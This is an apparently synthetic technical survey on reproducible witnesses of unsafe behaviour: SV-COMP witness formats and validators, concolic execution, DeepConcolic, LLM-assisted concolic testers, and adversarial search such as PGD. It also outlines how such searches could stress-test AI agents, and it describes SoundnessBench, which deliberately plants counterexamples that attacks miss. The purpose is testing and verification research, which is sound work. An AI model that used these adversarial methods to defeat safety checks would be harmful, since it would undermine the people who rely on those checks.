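# Reproducible witnesses for unsafe behaviour found by search in AI systems

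## What counts as a witness of unsafe behaviour

A witness is a concrete input or recorded run that violates a stated safety requirement, together with the details another person needs to rerun it and check the violation. The term comes from software verification. Researchers now search automatically for witnesses in neural networks, vehicle and robot controllers, language models, and agents that use software tools. The search may take days and use methods that few people understand, but checking a witness should not require that much time or expertise.

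In an invented example, an emergency-braking controller uses a distance sensor to decide when to brake. Its makers require the car to stop at least 2 metres short of a stationary obstacle whenever the car starts at no more than 20 metres per second, the obstacle is at least 60 metres away, and the road allows a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. A good controller can meet this requirement even at those limits, because the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop once braking starts, and a reaction time of up to half a second adds at most 10 metres. A search program runs thousands of scenarios in a simulator and finds one at those limits in which sensor noise delays braking by 1.2 seconds. The car travels 24 metres before it starts to slow and would need another 40 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.3 metres per second.

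The engineer saves a file so that her colleagues can reproduce the failure instead of relying on her description. The file contains the controller build, the simulator version and settings, the starting speed, distance and road, the seed of the noise generator, a short script that measures the gap, and the time at which the gap should fall below 2 metres, 3.7 seconds into the run. A colleague loads it on another machine and sees the gap fall below 2 metres at that time.

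Nobody can speak of a violation here without first fixing four things. The system S turns an input x into a run S(x). The set X contains the allowed inputs, in this case every combination of speed, distance and road that meets the three conditions. The safety property states what must never or must always happen. The checker C is the procedure that reads the trace, the ordered record of the run, and returns pass or fail. A violation is then the statement

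∃ x ∈ X : C(S(x)) = fail

or in words: there is an x in X whose run fails the check. "Always safe" is its negation, that C(S(x)) = pass for every x in X. If the system is partly random, the random draws become a further argument of S, and the same x may fail in some runs and pass in others.

The property and the checker are easy to confuse. If the property is "the car stops 2 metres short", the checker is the script that computes the smallest gap from logged positions, and that script can have bugs.

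### One run against a universal claim

"Always safe" covers every member of X, so one checked unsafe run refutes it, while passing runs establish it only if they cover all of X. This is feasible for a function of two bytes, which has 256 × 256 = 65,536 inputs that a laptop can run in moments. The same function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ inputs, which would take nearly six centuries at a billion runs per second. The braking scenario has continuous speeds and distances, so its inputs can't be listed, and proving safety requires reasoning about whole regions of X at once.

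A search that finds no error is weak evidence that a program is safe, as tests on programs with known faults show. *Testing in Formal Verification via Witness Generation* (Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz, 2026) compared test generators with verifiers (tools that try either to prove a property of a program or to find a violation) on 1,074 C programs that can all reach an error. The programs came from the benchmark set of the annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the leading test generator, FuSeBMC, found the error in 832 programs and missed it in the other 242. The leading verifier, CPAchecker, found it in 706. On a larger task set, pairing CPAchecker with a plain random tester under the same overall time limit solved 125 tasks that CPAchecker alone had not.

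*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes statistical guarantees, which attach a numerical error bound to a claim when a mathematical proof cannot be obtained. Such a bound requires inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. A search that targets unsafe behaviour does not draw its inputs that way, so its failure to find any does not establish the bound either.

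The words "sound" and "complete" describe these differences, but they cause confusion because people who write proofs apply them to the answer "safe" and people who hunt bugs apply them to the answer "unsafe". A method is sound for proofs if the property holds whenever the method reports "safe", and complete for proofs if it reports "safe" whenever the property holds. It is sound for bug reports if every violation it reports is real, and complete for bug reports if it reports a violation whenever one exists. For a tool that must always answer "safe" or "unsafe", soundness for proofs and completeness for bug reports are equivalent, because a tool that never calls a faulty system safe must flag every faulty system. Most tools may also answer "unknown", which lets them be sound in both senses but makes them incomplete.

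A test generator that runs each finding and checks it correctly is sound for bug reports but incomplete, meaning that the bugs it reports are real but it can miss others. Methods that replace the system with a simplified model allowing more behaviour than the real one can instead report false bugs. Their proofs are sound, because if no run of the model fails, no real run fails. But a failing run of the model may be a spurious counterexample, one that matches no real run, so it has to be executed on the system itself to find out whether the failure is real.

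A tool can also have bugs even when its method is sound on paper. In *Case Study on Verification-Witness Validators*, Beyer and Strejček examined the 57 entries in SV-COMP's main category from 2018 to 2022 and found only four that gave no incorrect answer.

### What the file has to hold

A witness file needs six items, each of which guards against a particular misunderstanding between the person who found the failure and the person who checks it.

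| Item | In the braking case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Fingerprint of the controller build | After a passing rerun, nobody knows whether the fault is gone or the rerun used different code |
| Environment | Simulator version, time step, vehicle and road model | The same input gives a different trace, and the cause could lie in the simulator |
| Input | 20 m/s, 60 m, 5 m/s², with the stated limits of X | There is nothing to run, or no way to tell whether the input was allowed |
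| Random seed or recorded draws | Seed of the sensor-noise generator | The braking delay changes from run to run, and one passing rerun settles nothing |
| Expected outcome | Gap under 2 m at 3.7 s, impact at 6.3 m/s | The colleague cannot tell this failure from some other one |
| Checker | Script that computes the smallest gap | Two people read the same trace and reach different verdicts |

SV-COMP's witness format records much of the same information for C programs. *Software Verification Witnesses 2.0* (Ayaziová, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) requires the name and version of the tool that produced the witness, the program files, a SHA-256 hash of each file (a fingerprint that changes if the file changes), the property, and the data model. The data model fixes the widths of the machine's number types, which can decide the verdict because a sum that overflows a 32-bit integer can fit in a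 64-bit one. The format has no field for a random seed. The sequential benchmark programs in effect treat randomness as input, taking their unknown values from specially marked input functions whose return values the witness can record.

The command line used to run the verifier is an optional field. This seems right, because whether an input is a witness doesn't depend on how it was found, by a lucky guess or by a week of search.

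The environment is the easiest item to leave incomplete, because few people could list every library their simulator loads. One remedy is to ship the whole environment. Entrants to ARCH-COMP 2026, a competition on verifying systems that combine physical motion with digital control, submitted their tools with a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for rebuilding the same software installation on another machine. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026), the organisers then ran all the tools on the same hardware.

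### Violation witnesses in software verification

Software researchers ran into the problem of uncheckable findings early. Model checking, which explores the reachable states of a program or of a model of it, had long returned a counterexample trace when a property failed. The trace is a path from the start to the bad state, but each tool wrote it in its own way. In *Software Verification and Verifiable Witnesses*, Beyer (2015) wrote that the reported paths were often not enough to reproduce the bug, which made them useless to the user. In the same year, Beyer, Dangl and colleagues defined a common exchange format for error witnesses in *Witness Validation and Stepwise Testification across Software Verifiers*, and the verifiers in SV-COMP began to attach a witness to every violation they reported. A separate program, the validator, reads the witness and tries to re-establish the violation.

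One kind of validator turns the witness into a test. *Tests from Witnesses* (Beyer, Dangl and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a C program that averages two bytes, a and b, by adding them and halving the sum. An assertion requires the mean to be at least half of a. The verifier's witness gives a = 2 and b = 254. Their sum, 256, does not fit into a byte and wraps round to 0, so the computed mean is 0, less than the required 1. A converter then writes a few lines of code that feed these values to the unchanged program and make it exit with code 107 if it reaches the error. Anyone with a C compiler can build the test, run it and check the exit code.

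A violation witness can be much less specific than this. Another valid witness for the same program doesn't fix the values of a and b, and states only that the sum and the mean are both 0 on the way to the error. According to the paper, 256 pairs of bytes fit this description. Two of them, (0, 0) and (1, 255), pass the assertion, because half of 0 and half of 1 are both 0 in integer arithmetic. The witness is still valid, because the format requires only that at least one of the executions it describes reach a violation. But the validator has to find that execution, and the less a witness specifies, the more of the original search the validator has to repeat. The extreme case is the trivial witness, which describes every path through the program and is as hard to check as the original task. For AI systems, this is a good reason to prefer a witness with concrete values wherever the search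 can supply them.

To test the method at scale, Beyer and colleagues collected 13,200 violation witnesses from 21 verifiers and used a refinement tool to produce 5,766 more detailed versions. At least one of four validators confirmed 14,727 of the 18,966 witnesses, and executing the generated tests alone confirmed 10,080. On witnesses that all four validators confirmed, the faster of the two test-based tools took 0.72 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 and 17 seconds for the two that used model checking.

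SV-COMP bases its scoring on these checks. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, a verifier earned one point for correctly reporting a violation, but only if at least one validator confirmed the witness. It lost 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong claim of safety. The validators processed 229,118 witnesses for C programs. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per task, while a validator had 90 seconds for a violation witness.

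Claims of safety can also have witnesses. A correctness witness supplies invariants, which are statements that hold at given points in every execution, to help the validator rebuild the proof. The validator must still establish something about all executions, which no test run can do. SV-COMP allowed five minutes for validating correctness witnesses.

### Three sources of false positives

A false positive is a reported violation that is not actually a violation. Under the definition of a violation, a report can be wrong because x lies outside X, the run S(x) does not recur as described, or C returns the wrong verdict.

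A run on an input outside X can be real without showing that the system is unsafe. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, uses as its main example an AI-generated report of a buffer overflow in cURL, a widely used data-transfer library, submitted to cURL's bug-bounty programme. The flagged line copies a string into a 40-byte buffer, but the code just before it compares the string's stated length with the buffer's size and prevents the copy if the string is too long. The buffer can therefore overflow only if the function that made the string returned a false length or left off the marker that ends a string. One can write such a function, compile it with the flagged code and watch the buffer overflow every time, but this doesn't demonstrate an overflow in cURL, because cURL's own function returns the correct length and includes the marker.

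In this example, X is the set of admissible ways to fill in the code that the language model did not see. Liu and colleagues generate runnable completions because a completion that compiles lets developers see and reject the report's hidden assumptions. Liu and colleagues also warn against making X too narrow. Some standard library functions break the usual string conventions, so an X that assumed every function follows them would hide real bugs. For the braking controller, an icy road that allows a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared is outside X, because the car would need 200 metres to stop and no controller could pass.

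A run may also fail to reproduce because the violation existed only in a simplified model, because the file lacks a piece of the environment, or because the system is random and the failure rare. Only the first of these makes the original report wrong, so a failed rerun does not show that the report was wrong. In the *Tests from Witnesses* experiment, no validator confirmed 4,143 of the 13,200 original results, yet the verifiers had raised only 679 false alarms, so most of the unconfirmed results concerned programs with a real error. In the 2026 comparison of test generators, Beyer and colleagues started from 10,935 test suites, each of which had already triggered an error when executed, and converted 10,897 of them into violation witnesses. The two validators that support the necessary features confirmed 9,739, which left more than a thousand real violations unconfirmed. Unconfirmed reports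 are therefore worth keeping for later examination.

A wrong checker is the hardest of the three to notice, because the input is allowed and the run repeats. For example, if the braking script checks the noisy sensor reading instead of the true distance, it will report a violation whenever the reading falls below 2 metres, even if the car is safely 5 metres away. Every rerun with the same seed will produce the same false report.

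Validators also make mistakes of this sort. In one hand-made test, the model-checking validator Ultimate Automizer confirmed a witness that set an input to 1,000,000, but its output showed that it had ignored that value and used 0, so it had found a different violation from the one in the file. Test-based validators make mistakes too. In the 2018 experiment, one of the two wrongly confirmed six false alarms, all in programs with floating-point arithmetic, which it supported only in part; the other, FShell-witness2test, confirmed none. A validator that is reliable for one property may be less reliable for another. By 2022, FShell-witness2test had been renamed CProver-witness2test, and Beyer and Strejček's case study tested it on a wider range of properties. It wrongly confirmed 2 of 5,177 invalid witnesses about reaching an error function, close to its earlier record, but 26 of 2,804 about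 memory safety. CPAchecker did worst on termination, the property that a program eventually stops, where it confirmed 21 of 56 invalid witnesses.

Those figures count only the witnesses that must be invalid because they report a violation in a correct program. A tool can also correctly report that a program is faulty but attach a witness that does not show the fault, and Beyer and Strejček know of no reliable automatic way to detect this. SV-COMP now settles most such cases by vote. If at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75 per cent of them agree, the majority's answer becomes the expected one, though tool developers may challenge it. The vote measures agreement, and validators often share techniques and development teams with the verifiers they check.

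## Concolic execution and the search for untried paths

The checks described so far start from a finished witness, but someone has to find it first. Random testing is a poor way to do this when the violation depends on an exact relation between two values. Suppose a function takes two 32-bit integers, a and b, and fails only if a is greater than 100 and b equals 3a + 7. For any given a, at most one value of b in about 4.3 billion triggers the failure, so a random tester would need more than 8 billion attempts on average.

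Concolic execution finds the failure in three runs. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the tool runs the program on actual values while also keeping a formula for how each variable depends on the inputs.

1. The tool runs a = 5, b = 0. Because a is not above 100, the function returns at once. The path condition, which is the set of branch conditions an input must satisfy to follow the same path, is a ≤ 100.
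2. The tool negates this condition and passes a > 100 to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints or shows that none exist. The solver returns a = 101, and b stays at 0.
3. The tool runs (101, 0). This run passes the first test but not the second, so its path condition is a > 100 and b ≠ 3a + 7.
4. The tool keeps the first part, negates the second, and solves again. The solver returns a = 101, b = 310.
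5. The tool runs (101, 310), and the function fails.

In general, the tool picks a branch on a path it has already run, keeps the conditions before that branch, negates that branch's own condition, and drops all later ones. Each run adds new branches to try.

*DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) introduced this loop for C programs. The tool also reads the source code to find where a program receives outside input, then writes a test driver that supplies random values there. *CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha, 2005) applied the approach to functions that take pointers. The input to such a function is a structure in memory, such as a linked list, so the tool has to work out the structure's shape as well as the numbers in it.

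### When the solver cannot handle a condition

Now suppose the second test compares b with hash(a), where nobody can practically work out a number from its hash. The solver has no useful formula for the hash function, but the run on (101, 0) has already computed hash(101), say 5820. The tool can replace hash(a) with 5820, solve b = 5820, and reach the failure without analysing the hash function.

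This substitution is correct only while a stays at 101. If the tool leaves a free, the solver may return a = 102, b = 5820, which satisfies every constraint it received. But hash(102) is a different number, so the new run leaves the predicted path. Adding a = 101 to the constraints prevents this, but it can hide paths. If the test were hash(a) = 42, the constraints would have no solution with a held at 101, and the tool would give up on a branch that some other a might reach. Luo, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Agentic Concolic Execution* that substituting concrete values sacrifices completeness and can make a formula unsolvable.

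Library calls cause a related problem in Python. *Concolixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) describes how a library function may accept a value that carries a formula but return a plain one. The tool then has no formula linking the result to the input, so it can't negate any later branch that tests the result. A run can also leave its predicted path because the solver's model of a library function is inaccurate, or because a file or the system clock changed between runs.

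The tool can detect when an input misses its target by comparing the new trace with the branch it expected. Such an input is still worth keeping if it reached new code.

Executing every candidate also allows Sen and Agha (2006) to claim, in *Cute and jcute*, that the combination avoids false warnings. The claim holds for reachability, because the tool reports a failure only after a real run has produced it. But the safety property may still be wrong, or the input may lie outside X, as in the cURL report. DART's driver, for example, simulates the most general environment the program could operate in, so it can call a function with values that no caller in the finished product would use.

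In a more elaborate case from Luo and colleagues, a tool had to reach the branch of the calculator bc that handles a failed memory request. The tool wrote a substitute memory allocator that fails from the 30th request onwards and ran bc with it, and the run took that branch. A failure there would count against bc only if its requirements cover a machine that runs out of memory.

### Too many paths, and formulas that grow

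A program with 30 independent yes/no branches in a row has 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and a loop adds a path for every possible number of repetitions. Godefroid states in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that running all feasible paths does not scale to large, realistic programs, and proposes generating tests compositionally instead. In *DART*, the abstract of a 2009 talk, Sen calls the explosion of paths a primary challenge for larger programs. Most tools therefore have a more modest goal, such as executing each line or each side of each branch at least once. The share of lines or branches that the tests have reached is called coverage.

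Even a single path can produce an unmanageable formula. Luo and colleagues use a short C program that takes two numbers, steps through every 32-bit floating-point value between them, and reaches a planted bug if there are 20 or fewer. There are 84 between 1.00 and 1.00001, so a run on those inputs repeats the loop 84 times and adds a condition each time. Negating only the last condition, which tests the count, fails because the earlier conditions already fix the count at 84. The tool has to negate the loop condition at one of the first 20 repetitions instead, so that the loop ends there. The constraint then describes up to 20 increments of a floating-point number, bit by bit, along with the library function that converts text to a number. KLEE, a long-established symbolic execution engine for C, lacks adequate support for such constraints. A specialised version that finds the bug took its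 developers more than ten months to build.

The problem itself is easy. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit values lie 2⁻²³ apart, so any two numbers there that differ by less than about 0.0000024 solve it. It becomes difficult because the tool encodes it in a low-level form. Regular expressions, checksums and encoded data cause similar trouble. When a solver runs out of time on them, the path remains unexplored, but this doesn't show that it is unreachable.

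### The on/off patterns of a neural network

A neural network's code has few ordinary branches, but many networks contain a close equivalent. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. The neuron is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. For any one pattern of on and off neurons, the network does only linear arithmetic, and an input produces that pattern exactly when it satisfies a list of linear inequalities. The pattern corresponds to an execution path, and the inequalities form its path condition.

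A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = 0.8 − h1 − h2

The safety property is that y never falls below 0 when x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1. The search starts from the seed (0.2, 0.6). The two sums are −0.4 and −0.2, so both neurons are off and y = 0.8. The path condition is x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. To try another pattern, the tool switches h1 on, keeps h2 off, and adds the violation it is looking for:

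x1 − x2 > 0

x1 + x2 ≤ 1

0.8 − (x1 − x2) < 0

The last line requires x1 to exceed x2 by more than 0.8. One solution is (0.9, 0.05). Running the network on it gives sums of 0.85 and −0.05, so h1 = 0.85, h2 = 0 and y = −0.05, which violates the property. Linear constraint solvers usually don't accept strict inequalities, so in practice one uses a small margin, such as y ≤ −0.01, which also leaves room for rounding errors.

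The same calculation works for all four patterns.

| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | y | Unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0.8 | none |
| on | off | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0.8 − x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 > 0.8 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 1.8 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 > 1.8 |
| on | on | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 1.8 − 2x1 | x1 > 0.9 |

The first row proves that no input with both neurons off can be unsafe. If the other three rows had also ruled out unsafe inputs, the four together would have proved the network safe. In this example, unsafe inputs fill 11 per cent of the square, so random testing would also have found one quickly. In a network with hundreds of inputs, they may fill a far smaller share of the input space.

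Checking every pattern soon becomes impossible, because 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Network verifiers therefore rule out many patterns at once. A concolic tester instead chooses a few patterns to try, so its search is incomplete.

### DeepConcolic

In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) present DeepConcolic, which they describe as the first concolic tester for neural networks. It checks for robustness, meaning that a small change to a correctly classified image should not change the label the network assigns. A changed image that gets a different label is called an adversarial example.

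DeepConcolic uses the solver to find inputs that increase coverage and only afterwards checks whether any of them changes the label, whereas the worked example used the solver to find a violation directly. The simplest of its coverage goals, neuron coverage, requires each hidden neuron to be on in at least one test. The tool runs its existing tests and finds the neuron that came closest to switching on without doing so. It rescales the neurons' sums before comparing them, because their typical size differs from layer to layer. It then builds a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The constraints switch the chosen neuron on and keep every neuron in earlier layers in its present state, and the quantity minimised is the distance from the starting image. If the solution is close enough to an image with a known label, the tool adds it to the test set.

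DeepConcolic measures distance either as L∞, the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or as L0, the number of pixels that change. The experiments limited L∞ to 0.3 and L0 to 100 pixels. Only L∞ fits into a linear program, so the tool uses a separate, slower optimisation method for L0. The witness (0.9, 0.05) differs from its seed by 0.7 in one input, so it would fail the 0.3 limit. That limit is there because robustness concerns only inputs near known examples, whereas the two-neuron property covers the whole square.

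Two other goals are based on finer details of neuron behaviour. Sign-sign coverage adapts a criterion that standards for aircraft and car software require. For each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, it requires two inputs between which both neurons switch state while all the others in the earlier layer keep theirs. Neuron boundary coverage requires inputs that push a neuron's sum above a set upper bound or below a set lower one.

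A fourth goal concerns how sharply the output can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant c if its output never changes by more than c times the change in its input. Two inputs that break this bound show that c is too low, and anyone can check them by running the network on both and dividing the change in output by the change in input. DeepConcolic looks for such a pair without a linear program. It starts from an image and searches the permitted neighbourhood for a second image whose output differs as much as possible. It then fixes the second image and searches for a better partner, and continues alternating between the two. For one image of a handwritten digit, a million random pairs never produced a ratio above 3.23, while this search reached 10.38. A high ratio suggests that small changes to the input may have large effects, but it doesn't mean that the network has misclassified anything.

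Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on networks trained on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic reached neuron coverage of 97.6 per cent on MNIST with the L∞ distance and 95.9 per cent with L0. DeepXplore, an earlier tool that compares several networks, reached between 81 and 83 per cent. It finished in seconds, whereas the experiments had a time limit of 12 hours. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic reached 85.0 per cent with L∞ and 98.6 per cent with L0, and DeepXplore reached between 78 and 83 per cent.

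The share of adversarial examples varied far more than the coverage did:

| Coverage goal | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not reported | not reported |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Some of these examples differed from the original image by the smallest possible amount, one pixel or 1/255 of the brightness range.

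A solver can also return inputs that satisfy the distance limit but make no sense. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of DeepConcolic with optional filters that specify X more precisely, to screen out such inputs. One of the paper's datasets represents human movement by 561 features computed from a phone's motion sensors. Unlike pixels, which can vary independently, features computed from one recording constrain each other, so a slightly changed vector may not correspond to any recording.

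### Is coverage a good guide to failures?

Coverage-guided testing assumes that tests which exercise more of a network's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 studies in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and listed the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

In the two-neuron network, tests can achieve full coverage and still miss unsafe behaviour. The input (0.6, 0.5) switches both neurons on and gives y = 0.6, so one harmless test achieves full neuron coverage. The inputs (0.2, 0.6), (0.5, 0.3), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5) cover all four activation patterns, but each gives a y of at least 0.6, even though three of the patterns contain unsafe inputs. The earlier search succeeded because its constraints included y < 0.

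Coverage is more clearly linked to failures in conventional software than in neural networks. A test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never executes, and programmers often write the safety property into the code as an assertion, which gives the violation a separate branch that the tool can try to reach. A neural network, however, evaluates every neuron on every input, and no particular neuron contains the error.

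DeepConcolic's results suggest the same conclusion. On MNIST, the two distance measures gave almost the same neuron coverage, yet the share of adversarial examples was 26 times higher with one than with the other. This is not a clean test of coverage, because the distance measure also decides which images count as close enough, but nobody could have predicted the difference from the coverage figures. Sun and colleagues treat coverage as a proxy for confidence in a network's safety, and their results give little support for that. Coverage seems more useful for spreading tests out, while a separate score for closeness to a violation guides the search.

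Chen and colleagues cite two later papers, both from 2025 and with some authors in common. One applies concolic testing to individual fairness in neural networks, and the other applies it to adversarial examples for Transformer classifiers. A violation of individual fairness is a pair of inputs, such as two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex but receive different decisions. To find such a pair for a ReLU network, the solver needs constraints for two copies of the network, one for each application. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to encode because their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply exponentials. Choosing an on/off pattern therefore no longer leaves only linear constraints.

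### Letting a language model write the constraints

Language models can avoid the low-level formulas that defeat conventional solvers. Luo and colleagues built ConcoLLMic, a concolic tester that uses a language model for most of what once required a purpose-built engine for each programming language. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model, so the error rates may not carry over to newer models.

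ConcoLLMic first has a language model insert a logging statement at the start of each block of source code, so that every run leaves a trace of the blocks it executed. After a run, one agent (a language model that can call tools) reads the executed code, picks a branch that the run did not take, and writes down the conditions an input must satisfy to take it, in plain English, program code or a formula. A second agent looks for a suitable input, and can run Python scripts or call a conventional solver to find one. It then writes a script that runs the program on that input. ConcoLLMic executes the script and keeps the input if the trace shows that it reached the intended lines or any other new code.

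For the floating-point program, the first agent asked for two numbers, the second at most 20 representable steps above the first. The second agent wrote a few lines of Python to step upwards from 1, then proposed 1.0 and 1.000002384185791, which triggered the bug.

On eight C and C++ programs, ConcoLLMic covered on average 233 per cent more branches than KLEE and 115 per cent more than SymSan, the best of the four symbolic tools in the comparison. It covered 81 per cent more than AFL++, a widely used fuzzer that makes random changes to inputs and keeps those that reach new code. AFL++ did better on one program, a YAML parser. The other tools ran for 48 hours, while ConcoLLMic stopped once it had gone 30 minutes without progress, usually within about four hours. Part of the margin comes from ConcoLLMic's ability to vary command-line options and network messages, which the symbolic tools support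 partly or not at all, so the figures do not measure reasoning about constraints alone.

With ConcoLLMic, each new input took 69 seconds and cost 21 cents on average, and testing one of the larger programs cost between 20 and 94 dollars. SymCC, one of the symbolic tools, produced more than 700 distinct inputs for bc in a minute.

ConcoLLMic also found 11 previously unknown bugs, nine of which the developers had confirmed or fixed. Luo and colleagues say that their method ensures no false positives, because each bug comes with a script that reproduces it. The script shows that the crash or other error happens, but the developers' confirmation is better evidence that it counts as a bug. KLEE-Pending, a variant of KLEE, found one further bug in krep, a text-search program. ConcoLLMic had reached the same place in the code but never tried the values that trigger the failure, so even in ordinary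 software, a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault.

The agents make mistakes, and execution catches most of the ones that matter. Luo and colleagues examined 50 attempts on an audio encoder that missed their target. In 36 per cent the target was unreachable in that build of the program, in 30 per cent the program hit a bug before getting there, and in 24 per cent the first agent had described the constraints wrongly. The check on whether an input reached its target is imperfect because it relies on logging statements that the language model placed. A standard coverage tool confirmed 84 per cent of the successes it reported. For C and C++, the bug reports are more reliable because they come from crashes and from standard detectors of memory errors and undefined behaviour. An agent's conclusion that no input can reach a branch is not a proof, and Luo and colleagues accept that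 their method cannot verify programs.

Concolixir, Chen and colleagues' tool for Python, gives the language model a smaller role. The model supplies some starting inputs, but the tool tries the conventional solver first and calls the model again only when the solver fails or coverage stops rising. The model proposes inputs and is not used to determine whether a path is possible. With GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, average line coverage rose by 15 percentage points on 22 functions from real projects and by 17 points on 75 library functions. The 1,190 runs cost $1.63 in total. On one function that searches text with regular expressions, coverage rose from 32 to 100 per cent.

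The solver added little coverage on the 75 library functions, where the model's starting inputs alone reached 77.3 per cent and the full system reached 78.7. It added more on the 22 real-project functions, raising coverage from 61.9 to 72.2 per cent. On three functions that the solver already covered completely, the model's suggestions lowered coverage by using up part of a fixed budget. Chen and colleagues measured only coverage, so their results do not show whether covering more lines exposed more bugs.

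Eslamimehr (2026), in *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration*, also has a model rank the untried paths and loosen constraints that the solver cannot satisfy. An input that satisfies the loosened constraints may not follow the intended path, so the tool runs each such input on the real program and recomputes its path condition.

### What would change if the target were an AI agent

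All of these language-model tools test ordinary software. ConcoLLMic's agents test programs such as a calculator, an audio encoder and a YAML parser, whose branches anyone can read in the source code.

An AI agent usually consists of a language model and a conventional program that passes text to the model, reads its replies and carries out the tool calls they request. A concolic tester could explore the conventional program by treating the model's reply as an input. If the program deletes a folder whenever a reply requests it, the solver would quickly produce such a reply, and running the program on it would delete the folder. But in actual use the model generates the reply, and the agent's inputs come from users, web pages and documents. The result is a spurious counterexample unless someone finds an input that leads the model to give that reply.

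Concolic execution of the model itself would require a path condition over billions of weights and the non-linear arithmetic of a Transformer, a far larger problem than the small image classifiers that DeepConcolic handled. A practical search would have to replace the solver with another method of proposing new texts, and define a path more coarsely than as a pattern of neurons, for example as the sequence of tools that the agent calls. It would still check each candidate by running it, but one run may not be enough because agents often choose their output partly at random.

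The checker would have to change as well. A memory-error detector works on almost any C program, whatever the program is for. But deleting a folder may be required in one task and a serious violation in another, so someone has to write a safety property for each task before the search can begin.

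## How attacks and verifiers find counterexamples in neural networks

In the two-neuron network, the concolic search wrote out the constraints for one on/off pattern and passed them to a solver. An attack is a kind of search that uses less computation. It runs the network, calculates how a small change to the input would alter the output, changes the input to bring the output closer to a violation, and repeats. Network verifiers combine attacks with a method that computes limits on the output for whole regions of inputs, so they can also prove that a region contains no counterexample.

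### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), needs a search score s(x) that falls as x gets closer to a violation. If the property is that y never falls below 0, y itself can be the score. For an image classifier, the usual score is the output for the correct label minus the highest output for any other label, so a score of 0 or less counts as a violation. The gradient ∇s(x) lists the slope of the score in the direction of each input. PGD repeats the update

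xₖ₊₁ = Π_X(xₖ − α ∇s(xₖ))

where α is the step size and Π_X, the projection, replaces a point outside the allowed set X with the nearest point inside it. When X is a box, projecting just means clipping each coordinate to its limits. Many attacks use only the sign of each slope, so that every input moves by the same amount.

Suppose the search starts at (0.6, 0.5) in the two-neuron network. Both neurons are on at this point, so y = 1.8 − 2x1 = 0.6, and the slopes in x1 and x2 are −2 and 0. With α = 0.1, each step raises x1 by 0.2. The first step reaches (0.8, 0.5), where y = 0.2. The second reaches (1, 0.5), where y = −0.2, which violates the property. Anyone can check this by running the network once on that input. A third step would take x1 to 1.2, but the projection returns it to 1.

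Each step of a gradient-based attack needs one run of the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient, and a graphics processor can run searches from many starting points at once. The attack doesn't require translating the network into constraints. Ordinary image classifiers usually have adversarial examples close to most images, so even a short search often finds one.

A failed search does not prove that the network is safe, because PGD uses only the gradient at the points it visits. At (0.2, 0.6), both neurons are off and y is 0.8 throughout the surrounding area, so the gradient is zero and a search that starts there never moves. A quarter of the square is flat in this way. Restarting from random points solves the problem here, but in a larger network the search can also stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest, or step over a thin unsafe region.

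In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have counterexamples that attacks would miss. They picked a point near the edge of each allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to resist PGD everywhere else. They then attacked each region with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained hidden. In the two networks they examined more closely, the hidden points lay very near correctly classified inputs. The average distance was 0.00026 in one network, where each input could move by 0.5, and 0.00073 in the other, where it could move by 0.2.

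### Bounds on every input at once

Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. Consider a weaker property of the two-neuron network, that y is at least −0.5 everywhere in the square. Interval arithmetic gives:

x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so h1 lies in [0, 1]

x1 + x2 − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so h2 lies in [0, 1]

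y = 0.8 − h1 − h2 lies in [−1.2, 0.8]

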